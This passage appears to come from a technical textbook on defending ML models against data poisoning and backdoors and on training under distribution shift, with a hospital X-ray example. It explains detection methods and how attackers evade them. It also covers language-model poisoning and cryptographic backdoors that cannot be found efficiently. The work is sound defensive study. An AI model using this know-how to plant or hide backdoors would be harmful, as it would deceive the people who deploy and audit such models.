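| Stage | Defence | What it does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final training run | Spectral signatures | Removes examples that are outliers inside a trial network | The training data, one trial run, an upper limit on the amount of poison |
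| Before the final training run | Sifting | Picks out a small subset that is very likely clean | The training data, several short trial runs |
| During training | Isolating and unlearning | Sets aside examples that the model learns unusually fast, then trains against them | Control of the training run |
| After training | Trigger search | Looks for a small pattern that sends any image to one class | The weights, some clean images |
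| After training | Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further to overwrite a backdoor | The weights, some clean labelled images |

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it. The reviewers think this focus on defences after training neglects the more effective stages, because the attack has already succeeded by the time training ends. But people who download a finished model can only use defences that act after training.

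### Spectral signatures

The later layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation. Tran and colleagues search these representations for outliers:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
2. For each class, compute the representation $R(x_i)$ of every example with that label, and subtract the class average $\hat R$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
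4. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed upper limit on poison.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The score has the same form as SEVER's but uses representations instead of gradients. The method fails on raw pixels because clean photographs of one class vary so much that the poisoned ones don't stand out.

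The paper also proves when the search must work. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class is poisoned, and the clean and poisoned representations each have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the two averages, the poison adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance along the line between them. A cut-off along $v$ then separates nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean data whenever

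$$\Delta^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

The guarantee requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ at 5% poison and about $24\sigma$ at 1%. It is therefore weakest against attackers who need few poisoned examples, though the search may still succeed where the proof does not apply.

In one test on CIFAR-10, the researchers added planes with one altered pixel to the 5,000 birds and labelled them "bird". This moved the class average by only 8% of its length, but it raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Removal usually left few or no poisoned images. In one run with 500 planted images, the trigger worked 99.8% of the time before removal and 1.2% after, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. In the least successful run the researchers reported, 57 of 250 planted images survived, but these were too few to install the backdoor, and the trigger's success rate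 fell from 74% to 2%.

The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so must apply the rule to every class. With a limit of 500 poisoned images per class, the rule removes 750 images from each of ten classes, and at least 7,000 of the 7,500 are clean. It removes just as many when there is no poison, and in the hospital's data the removed images could again be the children's X-rays.

The spectral signatures method also depends on poisoned data being separate from clean data in the model's representation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports an attack that produces little separation, against which the method caught no poisoned images in most cases.

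### Finding images that are safe to trust

Many other defences start from a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when some of those images are poisoned. One detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images when it had 100 clean images, but only 3% when one of the 100 was poisoned. A repair method cut an attack's success rate from 97% to 13% using 1,000 clean images, but only to 82% when eight of them were poisoned.

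Checking images by eye is not reliable enough. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional labellers and gave each 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. The labellers missed about a tenth of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed the labels. When the attacker had altered the images but left the labels correct, they missed over 86%, compared with the 90% that random guessing would have missed. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people may do better on full-size X-rays.

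Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, uses the fact that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data. Such a model has never seen the mark used as a sign of health, so it gets a marked pneumonia image labelled "healthy" badly wrong. The method therefore looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other. Trying every split is impossible, so each example gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and two networks train together:

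$$\max_\psi \sum_i (1 - w_i)\,\ell(\theta^*; x_i, y_i) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the parameters of an image classifier, and $\psi$ holds the parameters of a network of about 100 nodes that computes each example's weight from its loss. The classifier learns mainly from examples with high weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the examples left out are the ones the classifier gets most wrong. It starts with every weight near 1 and stops early, which keeps most of the data in the part the classifier learns from. The defender repeats this with different random seeds, combines the weights, and keeps the highest-weighted examples in each class.

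A trusted set can be smaller than 1% of the data, so the method can skip any doubtful example. Zeng and colleagues report that their sets contained no poison under a wide range of attacks. But unusual, genuine images also have high loss, so the trusted set will tend to lack rare kinds of patient.

### Examples learned too quickly

A model usually learns a trigger faster than the real task, because the same mark always comes with the same label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) uses this difference during training.

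Early in training, the method holds losses near a threshold $\gamma$. If an example's loss drops below $\gamma$, the training step is reversed to push it back up. Other examples train as usual. Poisoned examples tend to reach the threshold quickly, while many clean ones are still well above it. With the usual loss for classifiers, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, for the given label. If $\gamma$ is too high, the model does not learn the real task properly. If it is too low, the clean examples' losses also fall and mix with those of the poisoned ones.

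The defender then sets aside a small group of examples with the lowest losses. The rest of training, which no longer uses a threshold, lowers the loss on the remaining data and raises it on this group. This breaks the link between the mark and "healthy". The group does not have to contain every poisoned image, because they all share the same mark and unlearning the link on some of them can remove it for all.

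Early loss is much less useful for identifying clean examples. When Zeng and colleagues used it to pick clean images from a class attacked with a standard backdoor, 67.0% of their picks were clean, compared with the 66.7% that random picking would have given.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, works on a trained model. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that a trigger acts as a shortcut into the target class. Making a model classify every image as a bird normally takes a large change to each image, but a small change is enough if somebody has planted a trigger for "bird".

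For each class $t$, the defender takes some clean images and searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that specifies how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\min_{m,\,p} \ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards patterns that make the model $f$ output $t$, and the second penalises large masks. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) runs this search for up to 300 steps per class and stops early once the model's average confidence in $t$ reaches 99%.

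The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels, the median distance from that median (the MAD) is 6, and the mask for "bird" covers 12. The anomaly index is

$$\frac{|12 - 60|}{1.4826 \times 6} \approx 5.4$$

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. The usual alarm threshold is 2, which *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) equates with a 95% chance that the class is an outlier. This interpretation overstates the evidence when there are many classes. If mask sizes in clean models follow a normal distribution, each class has a 2.3% chance of having a mask that far below the median size, so about one in five clean ten-class models would trigger a false alarm.

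The hospital has the opposite problem, because its model has only two classes. Both masks are equally far from the median, so the index is $1/1.4826 \approx 0.67$ whatever their sizes, and the alarm can never go off. The hospital would have to compare its masks with those from a model it trusts.

The search can also find a trigger where none was planted. In a test in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the "trigger" it produced for an unpoisoned class looked like an actual airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable classification. The search can get stuck and miss even a simple patch, which is the kind of trigger it was designed to find. An attacker who uses a large, faint trigger avoids the mask-size test.

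If the search recovers a trigger, the defender can stamp it on clean images, keep their correct labels, and train the model a little further on them. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, this lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 19%. Fine-pruning repairs a model without needing the trigger. It removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes what is left. However, *Poison-then-Hide* describes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates, so further training does not always repair a model.

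### Language models

A language model learns from a large collection of text, then from examples of particular tasks, then from judgements about which answers people prefer. Zhao and colleagues point out that poisoned data can enter at each stage, so a defender has several datasets to check.

Methods designed for images transfer most easily to other models that sort inputs into classes. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures, label by label, to models trained on program code. The attacks in its tests succeeded every time, even with only 1% of the training data poisoned. A model that writes free text has no short list of classes, so the defender can't compare examples or search for triggers class by class. The defender first has to decide how to group the data, for example by task, and a poor grouping could hide the poison.

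### What hashes and provenance records can show

A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one pixel of an image changes its hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. If a hospital publishes a hash of each image and its label, a partner can later confirm that nobody has altered them. This is most useful for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, because whoever controls an address can replace the image.

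A matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since the hospital computed the hash. Data poisoned before then, with a fake image or a wrong label, will still match. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because saving the image in another format also changes the hash.

Provenance records list who supplied each example, when, and how it was processed. The hospital can use them to trace suspicious images to one source and remove everything else that source supplied, though they do not show that a supplier was honest. They also make certificates more useful. If the records are accurate and a supplier added only 40 images, a certificate for 40 insertions covers any attack that supplier could have made with them.

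Records of the data would not reveal tampering during training. Suppose the hospital pays a company to train its model and demands a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for some algorithms, the company could still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the hospital could supply the random numbers itself, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Producing the proof would still take considerably more work than the training.

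### Backdoor or natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without further assumptions, no method can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A cat in a hat, labelled "cat", is a plausible training image, but the trained model became more likely to predict "cat" whenever a test image contained a hat. ImageNet also has triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model predict "tennis ball", even when the photograph mainly shows something else.

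Every defence therefore assumes something about the clean data or the attack. Spectral signatures assume that poisoned examples are separate from clean ones in the representation, and Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small. Partition certificates are useful only when the data has features that predict well and appear in more examples than the attacker can plant. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to violate it.

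Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to violate, namely that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

or how much one more example changes the output. A working trigger must have high strength at some $k$, because it does nothing when no training example contains it and a great deal when all the poison is present. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender should worry about it first.

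To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how much each training image affected the output on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, and usually removed the top 10%. In all eight attack set-ups, accuracy on triggered images ended within one point of accuracy on clean images. In one set-up, accuracy on triggered images rose from 20% to 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

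The defence at first failed in one set-up because half the dataset contained enough poison to install the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned example therefore changed nothing, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% subsets fixed this. But a defence that takes 100,000 training runs is too expensive for a large model, so this is better evidence that the assumption is reasonable than that defenders can use the method in practice.

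The origin of a trigger matters when choosing a remedy, even though anyone can exploit a natural trigger such as a tennis ball. Suppose a hospital uses portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients, and the machines print a small "P" on each image. The letter then predicts pneumonia, although nobody planted it. Deleting the marked images would remove only poison if an attacker had added the letter, but here it would remove data from the patients on whom the model already does worst.

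### Backdoors that efficient inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that finding a backdoor may take more computation than anybody has, even if everyone agrees on what a backdoor is. In their setting, the attacker is the company that trains the model.

The simpler of their constructions uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The company builds a checker into the model. The checker treats some unimportant bits of each input as a signature on the rest, and overrides the model's answer when the signature is valid. Valid signatures are too rare for a tester to hit by chance. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography), no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.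 However, someone who reads the weights might notice the checker.

The other construction withstands an inspection of the weights as well. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer,

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

in which the $g_i$ are random draws from a normal distribution and training sets only the $w_i$. The company draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks normal but contains a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign and so flips the model's answer. Telling these draws from honest ones is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, whose difficulty is the basis of much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A defender who has the weights and the training data still cannot find the backdoor efficiently, whether with spectral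 methods or anything else.

Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but its gradient is zero for every loss function, which means gradient descent never changes it. They leave open whether a backdoor can both withstand fine-tuning and stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

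These results refute the claim that a defender can always find the evidence with acceptable effort, but only for attackers who control the training. An attacker who can only supply data is in a weaker position, because Goldwasser and colleagues take the success of spectral defences as a sign that poisoned data would probably be detectable. A hospital that trains its own model is therefore at much less risk from these backdoors than one that buys a model from a company it doesn't trust. The hidden-weights constructions also cover only shallow networks with random features, not deep networks whose layers are all trained by gradient descent.

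### Removing backdoors without finding them

A defender may be able to destroy a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper had already suggested adding random noise to the input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and adding more noise in response makes the model less accurate. An attacker can also corrupt the model's answers everywhere near one chosen input, so averaging over nearby points still gives the wrong answer.

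The later paper avoids this by querying the model far from the input in question. For example, suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, we pick a random $u$, use the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, since $0.85^3 \approx 0.61$. We can make an error very unlikely by repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the majority answer, without identifying the bad inputs.

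The same idea works for a model whose correct output is close to a linear function of $n$ input numbers. To label an input $x^*$, the defender draws two random points that lie on a line with $x^*$, chosen so that each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the input space. The attacker can corrupt only a small share of inputs without spoiling the model's overall accuracy, so the model is usually right at both points. The defender extends the line through the model's two outputs to estimate the output at $x^*$, repeats this with new points, and takes the median of the estimates. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with $n$.

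Small errors grow when the defender extends the line. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ at $x^*$, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For an X-ray with 10,000 pixels, the model's error on those inputs must be 200,000 times smaller than the error guaranteed at $x^*$. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth from roughly $n$ to $n^{0.9}$, which is about 4,000 for this X-ray before constant factors.

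Other versions cover polynomials and some simple rules, such as shallow decision trees. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied a related game at the same time and also found that defence is possible in some cases but not in others. In their game, the attacker chooses the data distribution, while the input to classify is random.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) call their results preliminary. Their defence assumes nothing about how the attacker built the backdoor, but the defender must know roughly the mathematical form of the function that maps inputs to correct answers. Nobody knows that form for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, which is why a hospital would use a neural network for the task.

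## The case for training against possible shifts

Clean training data do not protect a model from distribution shift. Ordinary training on the first hospital's data minimises the average loss there. Some researchers think this is the wrong objective when people will use the model elsewhere, and that the objective should specify the shifts the model has to handle.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. More photographs from the same source would not help, because the background predicts the animal in those too. Training therefore needs some information about the shift, and the methods differ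 mainly in what information they require.

### Importance weighting

The simplest case is a covariate shift towards a hospital that has already shared some unlabelled images. The average loss there equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\ell(\theta; x, y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)\,\ell(\theta; x, y)], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

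Under covariate shift, only the input densities differ, so each training example's weight is the test density of its input divided by the training density. If only the share of images from portable machines changes, from 10% to 35% as in the earlier scanner example, each portable image gets weight 0.35/0.10 = 3.5 and each fixed-scanner image gets 0.65/0.90 ≈ 0.72. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) is the standard reference for training on the weighted loss.

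Weights can only rescale the examples in the training set. If the second hospital treats children and the first has no images of children, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero for those images, and reweighting the images of adults cannot replace them. The method therefore requires that every kind of input that occurs in use also has some chance of appearing in training.

Thin coverage is a problem too, because a few images then carry most of the weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

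$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

A weighted average over $n$ images is roughly as noisy as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ images. For the scanners, 10,000 images have an effective sample size of about 5,900. Now suppose that children make up 1% of the training images but half of the patients in use. The 100 images of children get weight 50 and the other 9,900 get about 0.505, so

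$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000^2}{100 \times 50^2 + 9{,}900 \times 0.505^2} \approx 396$$

The hospital has collected 10,000 images and gets the precision of about 400.

The developer also has to estimate the weights. Estimating the two densities separately and dividing them tends to work poorly, because small errors in a small denominator become large errors in the ratio. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) instead estimate the ratio directly in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*.

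Some models don't need the weights, according to an argument that Tian (2024) presents in *Lecture 3* and credits to Shimodaira. Suppose that some setting $\theta^*$ of the parameters gives exactly the right $P(y \mid x)$, and that the loss is the negative log-probability of the true label. Then $\theta^*$ has the lowest expected loss at each $x$, and therefore under every distribution of $x$. Ordinary training with enough data will find it, and weights only add noise. Weights matter when a model is too simple to be right everywhere, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, because they determine where it is wrong.

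Large neural networks can usually fit every training example, so they are not too simple in this sense. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test photographs a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to that number. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed about a given test photograph, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison slightly overstates agreement among the weighted models, because each was a majority vote of nine networks, but the weights had clearly lost most of their effect.

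The effect of importance weights fades because a network that classifies every training example correctly can push the loss on each one towards zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by 256 still leaves it near zero. With no training mistakes left, the weights cannot shift mistakes from some examples to others. Byrd and Lipton started from a theorem that, when a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the widest margin. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account of the fading effect for deep networks.

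In practice, training often stops before the effect of the weighting has gone. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the most extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the parameters to the loss, also preserves some of the effect, because it stops the network from driving every loss to zero. Byrd and Lipton find this unsatisfactory, since the strength of the weighting then depends on a penalty unrelated to the shift. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not preserve the effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some images of one class from the training data, the networks favoured the other class, and reweighting the loss didn't restore the balance.

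### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Importance weighting prepares a model for one known target distribution. A developer who doesn't know the target can use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest average loss over a set $\mathcal{B}$ of distributions. Most of the effort in using DRO goes into choosing $\mathcal{B}$.

One family of sets contains reweighted versions of the training data. Blanchet and colleagues describe an adversary who may change the importance of each example within a budget. If the adversary gives example $i$ the weight $q_i$, with the weights summing to 1, the worst case is

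$$\max_q \sum_i q_i\, \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi(n q_i) \le \delta$$

Here $\phi$ is a convex function, usually zero at 1, so equal weights cost nothing and uneven weights use up the budget $\delta$.

A simpler rule caps each weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. The adversary then does best by spreading all the weight over the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, and the worst case is the mean of those losses. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Take the earlier example of nine images with loss 0.2 and one with loss 3. With $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR is the mean of the two highest losses, 1.6, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 3. An equivalent formula is easier to train with:

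$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\beta \left\{ \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i \max(0, \ell_i - \beta) \right\}$$

The number $\beta$ acts as a cut-off, and examples with losses below it have no influence on the next training step.

Minimising CVaR protects groups that nobody has recorded, because CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is an upper bound on the average training loss of any group that makes up at least a tenth of the training data. If portable machines supply 10% of the images, the bound covers those images even if the hospital never noted which machine took each one. But the highest losses may come from wrong labels rather than a neglected group.

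Reweighting cannot represent a new scanner, because it never produces an image that the training set lacks. Sets of distributions based on transport distance can represent one. The transport distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a budget of $\delta$, an adversary can move every image by $\delta$, or 1% of images by $100\delta$.

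For a linear model, guarding against possible shifts amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large parameters. Suppose the model has parameters $\theta$ and its loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of change in its score. Moving an image by a distance $r$ changes the score by at most $r\lVert\theta\rVert$, so an adversary who can move images by at most $\delta$ on average can raise the average loss by at most $\delta\lVert\theta\rVert$. Blanchet and colleagues show that several standard methods, including ridge regression, the lasso and dropout, are distributionally robust in a precise sense, though their inventors developed them for other reasons.

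For images, the hard part is choosing the distance. Darkening each of 10,000 pixels by 0.05 moves an X-ray a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.05 = 5$. Erasing a pneumonia shadow that covers 100 pixels and differs from its surroundings by 0.3 moves it only $\sqrt{100} \times 0.3 = 3$. A set wide enough to include the harmless darkening would therefore also include X-rays with the evidence of pneumonia removed.

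If the set of distributions is too wide, the model is trained for some that will never occur. One of the oldest choices, which Blanchet and colleagues trace to 1958, limits only the means and covariances, so even with tight limits it contains distributions very unlike the data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using what the developer already knows about likely failures to define a much smaller set.

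### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues divide the training data into groups and let $\mathcal{B}$ contain every mixture of them. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, because adding any other group would lower the average. The objective is therefore

$$\min_\theta \ \max_g \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$. The developer needs a group label for every training example, but not for the inputs met in use.

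Training keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, starting with equal weights. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, and an example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$ and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the group weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Change $\theta$ to reduce the example's loss, as in ordinary training, but multiply the size of the change by $q_g$.

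Suppose there are four groups with weight 0.25 each, $\eta_q = 0.1$, and the example has loss 2. Its group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.2} = 0.305$, and after rescaling it is 0.289, while the others fall to 0.237. A group that keeps producing high losses gains weight until the model improves on it and another group overtakes it. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the currently worst group, was unstable. They prove that for convex losses, the error of their version shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, but the proof doesn't cover neural networks. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

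Their best-known test is Waterbirds, which they built by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land. The table gives test accuracy for a network already trained on other photographs.

| Training | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
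|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard L2 penalty, long training | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely, strongly affects how much Group DRO helps. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for both average loss and worst-group loss, and Group DRO has nothing to correct. Byrd and Lipton met the same obstacle with weights. A strong penalty prevents a perfect fit, so the network must do badly on some examples, and the training objective influences which ones. Under such a penalty, ordinary training reached only 35.7% accuracy on the rare group's training images, while Group DRO kept accuracy on the worst group at 97.5%.

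Sagawa and colleagues conclude that Group DRO without strong regularisation does no better than ordinary training. Their test on classifying celebrities' hair colour supports this, since both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, but on Waterbirds Group DRO was 17 points ahead even without strong regularisation. A strong penalty raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the hair colour task to 86.7%. In a third task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, a stronger penalty did not help, but with early stopping Group DRO scored 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%.

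Models also overfit more on small groups. For Waterbirds with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, a group of 56 gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 only 0.03, so training puts more weight on the small group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

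Sagawa and colleagues tested fixed group weights, a seemingly simpler alternative to Group DRO, by sampling all groups equally often. They tuned regularisation and stopping time for each method. Equal sampling reached 88.0% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 91.4% for Group DRO, a gap of about two standard errors. On the sentence task it reached only 64.8%, below ordinary training. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always has the DRO solution among its minimisers, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. In a two-example illustration, the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to a worst loss of 1.

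The groups don't have to be exactly right. For the celebrity photographs, the intended groups combined hair colour with gender. When the researchers instead used lipstick, glasses and three other attributes to form 64 groups, accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 37.8% for ordinary training. Suitable validation data, the held-out examples used to choose settings such as the penalty, may be harder to obtain in practice. The Waterbirds validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water. A hospital with only three validation images from its rarest group could hardly use them to choose settings.

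### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO trains a model to handle changes in the proportions of groups in the training data, but a third hospital may be unlike any mixture of the first two. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for features that predict the label in the same way in every training domain, hoping that they will also do so in unseen domains.

Their example uses handwritten digits. The label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9, but the researchers flip 25% of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can get at most 75% right. They then colour each digit red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. A model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time in the test domain.

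Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour, with 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. DRO over the two training domains would not prevent this. Even in the worse domain, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and shape only 75%, so colour is the better predictor in every mixture of the two. Group DRO could help if somebody grouped the digits by colour and label, because colour always predicts the wrong label in the groups where the two disagree, but that person would already have to suspect that colour was unreliable.

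Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs to know only which domain each example comes from. It splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the image into features, and a final classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. With $R^e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training domain } e$$

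The constraint requires the same final classifier to be the best possible in every domain. Colour does not meet this constraint, because the best prediction from "green" has 80% confidence in one domain and 90% in the other. Shape does, because the best prediction from it has 75% confidence in both.

Solving this exactly is very hard, since each constraint contains an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ make the whole prediction, multiplies its output by a number $w$ fixed at 1, and penalises the model if a change in $w$ would lower the loss in any one domain:

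$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left| \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w\,\Phi) \right|^2_{w=1} \right)$$

Consider a colour model that is 85% confident in every prediction. It is underconfident where colour is right 90% of the time and would do better there with $w$ above 1, but it is overconfident where colour is right 80% of the time and would do better there with $w$ below 1. The derivatives are about −0.087 and +0.087, so their squares add up to 0.015. The colour model's total loss over the two domains is about 0.28 lower than that of a shape model with 75% confidence, so the shape model has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. The experiment used a far larger value. *Fishr* (2021) reports that a random search over 50 settings produced a weight of about 91,257.

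IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test domain. This was a large improvement on the baseline's 17.1% in the test domain, given that IRM was not told about colour. A network that saw the digits in grey, and so could not use colour, reached 73.0% in the test domain.

### Too few domains, or domains too far away

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that the method can fail at this. In their model, each input combines features that relate to the label in the same way in every domain with $d_e$ environmental features whose relation to the label changes between domains. They assume unlimited data, so the failures come from the objective itself.

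Suppose the mixing is linear and there are two environmental features, a letter the machine prints on the image and the exposure. On pneumonia images they average 2 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 2 at hospital B. On healthy images the signs are reversed, and the spread is the same everywhere. Neither feature is stable, but their sum averages 3 on pneumonia images at both hospitals, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same at both, and IRM would accept it as invariant. At a third hospital, where letter and exposure are unrelated to pneumonia, the sum would not help to predict it.

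In general, each domain adds one equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy, and each environmental feature adds one adjustable coefficient. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM's best solution is the intended one only if the number of training domains is greater than $d_e$. Otherwise, a solution that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the intended one. The coloured digits are an easy case because they have two domains and only one misleading feature. Medical images could have hundreds of misleading features, but few projects have data from hundreds of hospitals.

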